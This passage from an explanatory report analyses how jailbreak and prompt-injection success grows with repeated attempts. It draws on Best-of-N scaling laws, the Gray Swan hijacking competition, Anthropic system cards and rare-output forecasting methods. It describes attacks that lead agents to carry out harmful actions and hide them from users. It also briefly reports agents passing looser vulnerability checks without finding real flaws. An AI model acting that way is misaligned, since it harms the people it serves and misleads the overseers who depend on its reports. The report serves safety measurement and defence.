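Researchers observed the power law before they had this explanation for it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) fitted the curve −log(ASR) = aN^(−b) to several models and used it to forecast success from a tenth as many samples. When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is close to 1 − ASR, so the curve is approximately the Beta model's, with b in place of α. However, the data were not simple repeated draws, because Hughes, Price and colleagues sampled in batches of 60 and stopped attacking each goal at the first success or after 10,000 attempts, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) notes.

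The share of goals a model still resists after N attempts follows a power law only if some goals have success chances arbitrarily close to zero. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) considers the case where every attempt has at least some minimum chance m of success, even on the hardest goal. The share still resisted then shrinks by an extra factor of (1 − m)^N, which eventually falls faster than any power law because it is exponential. With a minimum of 1%, fewer than one goal in 20,000 would still be resisted after 1,000 attempts. The paper reports this faster pattern for strong attacks on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model. A stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law under attack.

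Under the exponential law, anyone misusing a model can achieve nearly all their goals with a moderate number of attempts, while under a power law with a small α, some goals stay out of reach even after a very large number.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, doubts that the exponential pattern reveals much about the model. Any finite list of goals contains a hardest one. Once nearly all the others have been achieved, the curve for the whole list becomes the curve for that one goal, and repeated attempts at a single goal with a fixed chance of success follow an exponential pattern, just as coin flips do. In Biroli's experiments with 400 harmful requests, the exponential stretch began about where this argument predicts, and later when the list was longer.

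Biroli also rejects a fixed power law, because the exponent in the main experiment rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred. Biroli instead assumes that the logarithm of each goal's chance of success roughly follows a bell curve, which makes extremely hard goals rarer than in the Beta model. Biroli fitted both models to results from up to 100 randomly altered versions of each request, then extrapolated to 10,000 versions. The fit for the new model used 300 outputs from each version, or up to 30,000 attempts per request. The new model's forecasts of the share of requests still resisted were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model on the two target models. Both targets were small open models, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems.

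The earlier data show signs of the same drift, though. Nine of Feng and colleagues' twelve predictions for 1,000 attempts were too low and two were too high. Hughes and colleagues noticed that the curve for some models, including GPT-4o, bent slightly, with success growing faster than their power law predicted. If that pattern is general, extrapolating with a fixed exponent tends to underestimate how often persistent attackers succeed, although it is still much more accurate than the task-by-task calculation.

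A judge's false positives build up over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. On the same outputs from one model, one of Biroli's automated judges marked 4.4% as harmful and another marked 0.3%. People who checked samples without knowing the verdicts agreed with 14% of the first judge's positives and 79% of the second's. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless outputs as harmful, it will record a success on 95% of goals within 300 attempts, even if the model never gives harmful help.

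### Many people attacking one model

In the Beta model, the chance θ depends on the goal and the model under attack, not on who makes the request. Ten people who each make 100 similar attempts at one goal are therefore equivalent to one person who makes 1,000. With the GPT-4.1-mini values, there is about a 10% chance that all 1,000 attempts fail. If each person instead had a distinct approach with its own independent draw of θ, the chance that all 100 of one person's attempts fail would be about 23%, and the chance that all ten people fail would be less than one in a million.

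Real groups fall in between. People have different ideas, but they are all attacking models produced by the same training, and if a model reliably recognises one kind of request as harmful, a thousand people sending that kind of request will mostly fail together. Under the fitted values, a hundredfold increase in the number of people making similar attempts would cut the share of goals still resisted by a factor of only 5.5. Biroli found that the chance of success depends on the wording as well as the goal, so sampling more outputs from the same wording eventually adds less than trying new wordings.

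Attempts can also be linked in a way that helps attackers. Someone who learns from failures will have better odds on the hundredth attempt than on the first, and a method that one person discovers can help others. Safeguards and account bans affect how quickly methods spread. Neither the coin-flip formula nor the Beta model accounts for learning.

### Evidence from a hijacking competition

Red-teamers are testers who act as attackers. Much of the data they have published by number of attempts is about hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection. In hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. This differs from a user asking a model for harmful help, because the hijacker doesn't need an account with the developer and the person using the agent is a victim.

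The success rates can also differ widely. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect ones. Hijacking rates therefore shouldn't go into an estimate of misuse by users. They are more useful as evidence about how success grows with repetition.

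*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports attempts to hijack an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% within 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the probability of the agent resisting all 25 would be less than one in a billion. But success rates differed widely between tasks, and the rate for stealing the files was low.

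Improving the attack raised the success rate more than repeating it did. In another part of the tests, CAISI and its British counterpart developed attacks specifically for this model, which raised the single-attempt rate from 11% to 81%.

A far larger dataset comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. An attempt was one piece of planted text and the agent's response to it. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid this from its user.

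Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, attacks should have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13 of the 37 (35%). Part of that gap may be because participants chose which scenarios to attack and probably neglected some.

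Reruns give better evidence that the odds are unequal. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, those on the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had a 0.5% chance of success, nearly all of its reruns would have failed. The average must combine a great many texts that almost never work with a few that usually do. An attacker who finds one of those few can expect far better odds on the next attempt than the average suggests.

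The 464 participants were also far from independent sources of attacks, since a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person submitted a group of 63 nearly identical texts that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Models also shared weaknesses. In a sample of successful attacks, those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same asymmetry.

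For each model, the total number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This doesn't show that every attempt had the same chance of success, because the total includes repeated successes in the same scenario. It could keep growing at the same pace even if every attempt failed in most scenarios.

The competition's rates are probably higher than real attackers would achieve with a single attempt of this kind, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers asked for developers' additional filters to be switched off.

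### Results in developers' system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety published with its release, gives hijacking results for different numbers of attempts. The coding and computer-use tests used an automated attacker that could refine its attack over 200 attempts, and the browser tests allowed ten. The last column below shows what the coin-flip formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

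| Model and setting | Attempts | Success per attempt | Goals or scenarios that fell | Coin-flip prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 9.7% | 57.1% | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 200 | 0.3% | 10.0% | About 45% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding, with safeguards | 200 | 1.6% | 25.0% | 96% |
| Sonnet 4.5, browser | 10 | 20.5% | 54.2% | 90% |
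| Opus 4.5, browser | 10 | 6.4% | 18.8% | 48% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 10 | 0.29% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

All of these results come from models with extended thinking switched on. The formula comes close only in the last row, where the success rate is so low that the prediction for ten attempts can't be far off. Elsewhere it predicts far too many successes. The attacker in the coding and computer-use tests could learn as it went, which should have pushed the results above the prediction, but differences between goals evidently outweighed the learning.

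The computer-use figures probably come from only 14 goals, because every percentage for 200 attempts is a multiple of one fourteenth. If so, attacks succeeded on 11 goals without safeguards and 8 with them. The 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 14 runs from about 49% to 95%.

The same tests may contain another reversal. Without extended thinking, 19.0% of single attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 and 35.4% against Opus 4.5. Within 200 attempts, however, attackers achieved 92.9% of the goals against Sonnet 4.5 and 85.7% against Opus 4.5, a difference of one goal out of 14. This is better evidence that Sonnet 4.5's advantage disappeared than that the order reversed.

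The per-attempt rate also depends heavily on the attacker. An older version of the automated attacker had a success rate of 0.29% with a single attempt and 7.1% within 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in computer use without extended thinking. A stronger version raised those rates to 20.0% and 85.7% against the same model in the same mode. Anthropic points out that the stronger attacker was optimised against Claude in a simplified setting, and expects lower rates in real use.

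Grading can also change the results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave Opus 4.5's failure rates on a Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. From the 4.7% rate, the coin-flip formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the reported figure, but 99% for 100. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic gives Opus 4.5's rate for 100 attempts as 16.5% and explains that it and Gray Swan had corrected grading mistakes. The later figure covers only indirect attacks, and the earlier one may have been broader, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

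Newer models do considerably better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes resistance to hijacking as one of the model's largest gains in agent safety. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In browser tests, no attack worked in any of 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to the same attacker. Safeguards around the model can account for much of the protection in such tests. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

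Even without a Beta model, the success rate within 15 attempts limits what the rate can be for more attempts. If attackers achieve 2.0% of goals within 15 attempts, they will achieve at least 2.0% and at most about 24% within 200. The upper limit is the share they would achieve if every goal were equally hard (1 − 0.98^(200/15)). It assumes that further attempts are of the same kind, so a better attack could exceed it.

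An average success rate per attempt is much less informative. OpenAI's 3.77% success rate for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol is an average across its test environments. That average is consistent with attackers achieving anywhere from 3.8% to 98% of their goals within 100 attempts at each.

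## Forecasting rare successes across millions of requests

A deployed model faces persistent attackers who repeat one goal, but it also receives many different requests from different people, most of them sent once. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 harmful requests before release and the model refuses them all. By the rule of three, the model could still answer up to about 0.3% of such requests, or about 300 in every 100,000.

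Jones and colleagues try to learn more from the same 1,000 requests by measuring each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single output contains a harmful answer. A model might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering one harmful request and a one-in-a-trillion chance of answering another. Sampling one output for each would almost certainly yield two refusals, even though the first request is a billion times more likely to produce a harmful answer.

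A few requests often account for most of the risk. Suppose ten requests out of 100,000 each have a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the rest each have a one-in-a-billion chance. The expected number of harmful answers is one from those ten and 0.0001 from all the others combined. A random test of 1,000 requests would miss all ten about 90% of the time. A forecast therefore has to account for requests that are riskier than any in the test.

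### Three measures of risk

For a set of n requests, Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in the set, roughly the success rate of the best single request that anyone sends.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. It counts requests that work routinely.
- Aggregate risk, in their sense of the term, is the chance of at least one harmful output when each request gets one output.

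All three depend mainly on how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of requests grows.

### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The inner logarithm turns tiny probabilities into manageable numbers, so in base 10, −log p is 3 for a probability of 0.001 and 5 for 0.00001. The outer logarithm makes equal steps in the score correspond to equal ratios between values of −log p, and riskier requests get higher scores.

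Next, the forecaster takes the ten highest scores in a test of m requests. About one request in m should score as high as the top one, two in m as high as the second, and so on. If S is the share of requests that score above ψ, the method assumes that in the upper tail

log S = aψ + b

and finds a and b by ordinary least squares. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives the score that about one request in n would exceed, −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed.) Converting that score back into a probability gives the forecast of worst-query risk.

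In an invented test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 0.001, the tenth riskiest has 0.00001, and the other eight scores lie on the line between them. Moving from the riskiest one in 100 to the riskiest one in 1,000 cuts −log₁₀ p from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log₁₀ p by 0.6 again, giving 1.8, 1.08 and 0.65. With natural logarithms, a is about −4.5 and b about −15.6.

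| Number of requests | Forecast score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability | Chance of at least one harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −1.42 | 1.6% | 8% |
| 100,000 | −0.91 | 8.3% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.40 | 22% | Over 99.9% |

The last column averages over the possible sets of requests, with one output for each. About 87% of the expected harmful outputs come from the riskiest 0.1% of requests, and the test contained only one request from that group.

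The forecast is therefore sensitive to the riskiest test request. If that request's probability had happened to be 0.32% instead of 0.1%, refitting the line would raise the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 requests from 8.3% to 20%.

The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel, has a tail in which log S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues give an intuitive argument, though not a proof, for expecting the Gumbel here, by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training.

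### Results for hazardous requests

The main experiments covered 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 requests for information about each one. Jones and colleagues then measured elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. These models were released in 2024, so the results are useful for judging the forecasting method but are weak evidence of how risky current models are.

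Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the riskiest request in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores (the log-normal method), which predicts extreme requests mostly from ordinary ones. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

| Quantity | Typical error, ten highest scores | Typical error, log-normal |
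|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test requests | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The ten-score method was clearly better, but its typical error was still large, at 47-fold. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 47-fold average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Larger tests improved accuracy, and when Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

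The direction of the errors matters too, since a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The ten-score method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72%.

Jones and colleagues also found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single request has a high elicitation probability. In the invented example, the chance of at least one harmful output is 58%, although the most effective request works only 8.3% of the time. A developer who searches only for requests that reliably defeat the safeguards could miss this risk.

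Most of these experiments counted an output as harmful only if it matched one fixed sentence. Researchers can calculate a model's probability of writing a given sentence in a single pass, even if it is one in a trillion, whereas estimating it from samples would take trillions of outputs. But a model can give the same information in many other wordings, so the probability of the fixed sentence understates the chance of a harmful answer by an unknown amount.

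To address this problem, Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 requests and counted the share that contained a key term anywhere. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the riskiest test request would remain the riskiest. When the true worst-query risk was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast also exceeded 50% in three cases out of four. The key term is still a crude proxy for a useful answer, because a useless answer can contain it. These probabilities were also much higher than those of the fixed sentences, and probably easier to forecast.

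### Better estimates of harmful answers

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) later reduced the number of outputs needed to measure the chance of a harmful answer directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, they use importance sampling, which draws outputs from a source where the rare event is common and then corrects for the difference. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample from the altered version, and weight each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If an output is 1,000 times as likely in the altered model, it counts as a thousandth of a success. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. An automated judge decides which outputs are harmful, so its mistakes carry over into the estimate.

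Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to accurately forecast the riskiest of a set of unseen requests. But the task was easy. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, put a random 30% of the rewordings in the test set, and forecast the other 70%. The set they forecast was little more than twice as large as the test set, and nearly every request in it had a close paraphrase in the test set.

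None of the rewordings was meant as an attack, yet some changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the estimate rose from about one in 8 million to 28% in the riskiest of the 25 versions. An elicitation probability applies only to the exact wording tested, so a test with one wording per topic could easily miss the dangerous ones.

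### When the forecast is too low

The hazardous requests in the main experiments all came from one model following one set of instructions, so they were probably more alike than requests from real people. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, also tried the worst-query forecast on real requests labelled "toxic" in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured risk as the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low for a set of requests only eight times the size of the test.

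They trace the error to several sources. Noise in the few highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, which fits a remark by Jones and colleagues that their forecasts tended to be slightly high, and more so over longer distances. If the true tail curves away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most worrying source for misuse is a rare kind of request that happens to be missing from the test, because the line then describes only the common kinds and the forecast can be far too low.

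If scores on common requests carry little information about rare ones, fitting a better curve won't improve the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its highest risk scores follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, but by a factor of only about 3 on the toxic requests. They tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

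Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the regularity Jones and colleagues found may reflect the mix of prompts more than the model's behaviour. If so, a line fitted to one collection of requests may not fit another, even with the same model.

### When users send different requests

The method assumes that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They hope that past requests will often be representative, and suggest building tests from earlier usage or a small trial release.

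OpenAI has tested that idea for ordinary use by replaying past conversations with a new model in place of the old one and counting unwanted replies (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). Across several GPT-5-series releases, the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report a 21-fold underestimate of how often GPT-5.4 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real software. They calculate that the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect simulation.

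That is reassuring about shifts in ordinary requests from one version to the next, but it is much weaker evidence about misuse, because most of the traffic came from people with no harmful aim. The method also counts failures without extrapolating, and OpenAI puts the lowest rate it can measure at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although they were more accurate for the rates that changed most.

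Attackers are harder to sample in advance because they respond to what the model does. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse experiments to attackers who don't adapt. A real attacker can reword a refused request, as in the 25 versions above, or repeat one that has worked. In the invented example, someone who found the request with an 8.3% chance and sent it 30 times would have a 93% chance of at least one harmful answer, but the formula for aggregate risk counts that request only once. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of risk scores can look almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail. Test requests that closely match ordinary traffic therefore offer little protection against a small group of people sending something different.

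Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and refit the line as new requests arrive. This would pick up gradual changes, but a new method that worked well from the start could cause harm before the forecast reflected it.

### How far to extrapolate

Jones and colleagues forecast worst-query risk for sets up to 900 times the size of their smallest tests. They argue that checking forecasts against billions of requests would be too expensive, and that forecasting at that scale takes only "slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 requests to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, twice the range they tested, and leaves more room for the trend to curve and for rare kinds of request to appear.

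How far a forecaster must extrapolate depends on which requests are counted. If the test consists of harmful requests, n should be the number of harmful requests in deployment, not all traffic. A model that receives 1,000 harmful requests a day would receive 365,000 in a year, which is 365 times the size of a 1,000-request test and within the range that Jones and colleagues tried. Sampling all traffic would avoid having to guess the number of harmful requests, but nearly all of the sample would be harmless and the forecaster would have to extrapolate much further.

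### Searching for the worst request

Developers can also search for dangerous requests directly, with human red-teamers or an algorithm that keeps improving a prompt. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find a request so unusual that nobody would send it, or miss a common one. The first problem matters less for misuse than for accidents, because attackers can run similar searches and find the same unusual requests.

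*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) notes that a search for failures shows where a model fails but not how often, because it deliberately over-represents failures. Importance sampling can estimate that frequency if the forecaster knows how much more common each request is in the search than in real use.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used very small models to compare searching for rare cases with extrapolating from ordinary ones. They estimated how often random input text would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. The true rates, which they measured with about 4 billion samples per model and type of text, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was allowed only about 65,000 runs of the model. Two methods searched for inputs that produced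 the token, then reweighted them to correct for the search. Two others fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores and extended it into the tail. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and searching generally beat extrapolating.

Wu and Hilton still see a need for extrapolation because a search has to find at least one example. When it finds none, it may give an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, observe that this often happens for the rarest outputs. They instead break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. They also show that the best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates, an older method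 that tended to guess too high did better.

Eshra and colleagues used a similar chain on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, they studied excessively long replies and drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, so their probabilities are not estimates for real use.

Pernice and Aranguri instead estimate the risk of a single known request. They blend a model with a version that no longer refuses, measure how often the blends comply, and extrapolate to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, their method needed up to 30 times fewer outputs than ordinary sampling to separate requests that the model answered at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answered. The method requires a less safe version of the model, which developers usually have but outside testers of a closed model generally don't.

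## Finding the attempt that worked

pass@k counts a success whether or not anyone can recognise it, so it measures what an actor can use only if the actor has a good verifier.

Let p be the share of attempts that succeed, t the rate at which the verifier flags true successes, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of failures that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged results that are real is then:

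pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1% of attempts succeed (p), the verifier flags 90% of successes (t), and an actor makes 10,000 attempts. A hundred of them succeed, and the verifier flags 90 of those. If it also flags 30% of the 9,900 failures (f), that adds 2,970 false positives, and only 2.9% of the flagged results are successes. If f is 0.1%, it flags about ten failures, and 90% of the flagged results are successes.

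A flag multiplies the odds of success by t/f. The odds start at 1 to 99, and a flag from the first verifier multiplies them by 3, while a flag from the second multiplies them by 900. When successes are rare, missed successes matter much less than false alarms. If t were halved to 45%, the second verifier's flags would still be right 82% of the time, and the actor could make up for the missed successes with twice as many attempts.

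Dolan-Gavitt, in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, makes the same point with a medical test. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and the test is right 99% of the time, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

Making more attempts doesn't increase the share of flagged results that are real successes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the chance that an actor who picks one flagged result at random picks a real success. After N attempts, this chance is (pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the share of all attempts that the verifier flags. As N grows, the chance levels off at pt/s, which is the share of flagged results that are real, as given by the first formula.

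| Attempts | Chance that a success exists | Chance of picking one, f = 30% | Chance of picking one, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 2.9% | 57% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 2.9% | 90% |

The ceiling applies to an actor who can act on only one result. Someone who can test every flagged result will eventually find a success, after an average of 34 tests with the first verifier or 1.1 with the second. How difficult this is depends mainly on the resources each test takes.

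### What more checking can and can't fix

In Iyengar's example from school-competition mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, attempted each problem many times. At least one answer was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) was an influential early warning about this gap. It used sets of programming problems with automatic tests, including the 164 that Chen and colleagues had written for Codex. The original tests served as the verifier, and a larger hidden set showed which of the passing programs were correct. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. For some models, they were wrong so often that even unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

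Stroebl and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model with a high penalty it could be zero. The penalty represents the damage from bugs in software that people use. A criminal who can try out a wrong result with little effort or risk faces a much smaller penalty and has more reason to keep making attempts.

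Iyengar's later experiments confirm that false alarms limit repeated sampling, and also show that f rises with the model's ability. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, while f is the share of wrong programs that pass. A better model writes fewer wrong programs, but a larger share of those pass.

Asking several AI judges doesn't necessarily help, since they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight judges. A majority vote can even reduce the share of accepted answers that are right. If voting raises the acceptance rate for right answers (t) from 80% to 90% but also raises the rate for wrong answers (f) from 40% to 50%, true acceptances grow by an eighth and false ones by a quarter. In Iyengar's data, voting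 reduced the share on the mathematics test but not on a set of science questions.

### Software vulnerabilities

The best data on searching with AI come from software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to make a program do something its owner doesn't want. In 2025, Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, tested o3, an OpenAI model, on a flaw he had already found by hand in a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He sent the model the relevant 3,300 lines of code 100 times, so an attempt was one model output. It found the flaw 8 times, reported no flaw 66 times, and made 28 false reports. (These published counts sum to 102.)

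Of the 36 reports of a flaw, 22% were right. The false-alarm rate was about 30%, as in the first example above, but the reports were more likely to be right because the success rate was 8% instead of 1%. When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines of code, the model found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but among the other reports he noticed a flaw he hadn't known about. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

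Heelan could mark the reports of the known flaw quickly because he knew what to look for. Somebody with his expertise had to read the rest to find the new flaw. He later discovered that some of the model's reports had described a weakness in his proposed fix for the known flaw, and he doubted he would have read every report carefully enough to spot it. He wrote in a reply to a reader that 99% nonsense wouldn't matter if there were a way to filter it out.

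Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, calculate the cost of each real flaw by adding the cost of generating candidate reports to the cost of checking them, then dividing by the number that prove real. Suppose 1,000 reports cost $2 each to generate, 2% are real, and an expert earning $100 an hour spends half an hour checking each one. The total is $52,000 for 20 real flaws, or $2,600 per flaw, of which only $100 is the cost of generating reports. An automatic check that cost almost nothing would reduce the cost per flaw to about $100.

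For some software flaws, it is possible to check which attempts worked. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe 1,000 agent runs that searched for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. A fair price for that flaw is the total cost of all the runs minus the value of the other findings.

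Most of these searches targeted memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A standard tool detects such errors while the program runs, so the agent can prove its claim by triggering one. Carlini and colleagues report no false positives with this detector, and all 112 Firefox bugs they had reported using an earlier model, Opus 4.6, were real. By the rule of three, up to about 2.7% of similar reports could still be false, far below Heelan's 78%.

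The detector can confirm that an error exists, but not that an attacker could use it. One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, was real and 16 years old, but Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to do much with it. The detector also can't help with logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in someone it shouldn't, because the program never does anything forbidden in itself. Carlini and colleagues say they lose their near-perfect check for these flaws.

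Dolan-Gavitt, of the security company XBOW, extends automatic checking to some of these cases. One method is to hide a random string where an outsider shouldn't be able to reach it. An agent that returns the string has almost certainly got in, whatever it writes in its report. A stricter check produces fewer false alarms but misses more real flaws, so the designer has to balance f against t.

He also describes three occasions when an agent passed a looser check without finding a real vulnerability. An agent that keeps working until it passes the check will look for weaknesses in the check as well as in the target, so f can rise with the effort put into each attempt, although the formula treats it as fixed.

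### Human review as the bottleneck

Searching is now cheap, so the shortage is of people to check the results. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts from its search of open-source software and calls independent human review "the rate limiting step". Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives earlier counts.

| Findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
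| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The firms had reviewed more than three times as many findings by November, but the number still unreviewed grew from about 21,000 to 32,000. Of the 5,087 reports to maintainers (the people who look after a piece of software), 3,225 went directly to them without the outside review.

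The 94.2% confirmation rate for November shouldn't be applied to all 37,966 candidates. As Help Net Security notes of the May figures, the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample and may have been the most promising ones. The rate also includes flaws already reported by others and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

It falls further if success means finding a serious flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, of 1,752 assessed findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical severity, reviewers confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. In an earlier batch of 198 findings, reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. For an attacker who needs a serious flaw, the relevant rate is therefore closer to 62% than 91%, and even a serious flaw may not suit the attacker's target.

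Reviewers have also lost a quick way to screen reports. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), clear writing and a coherent structure used to be useful signs of a serious report. Now anyone can generate a report that looks right, so reviewers have to check whether the flaw it describes exists.

### When profit is the check

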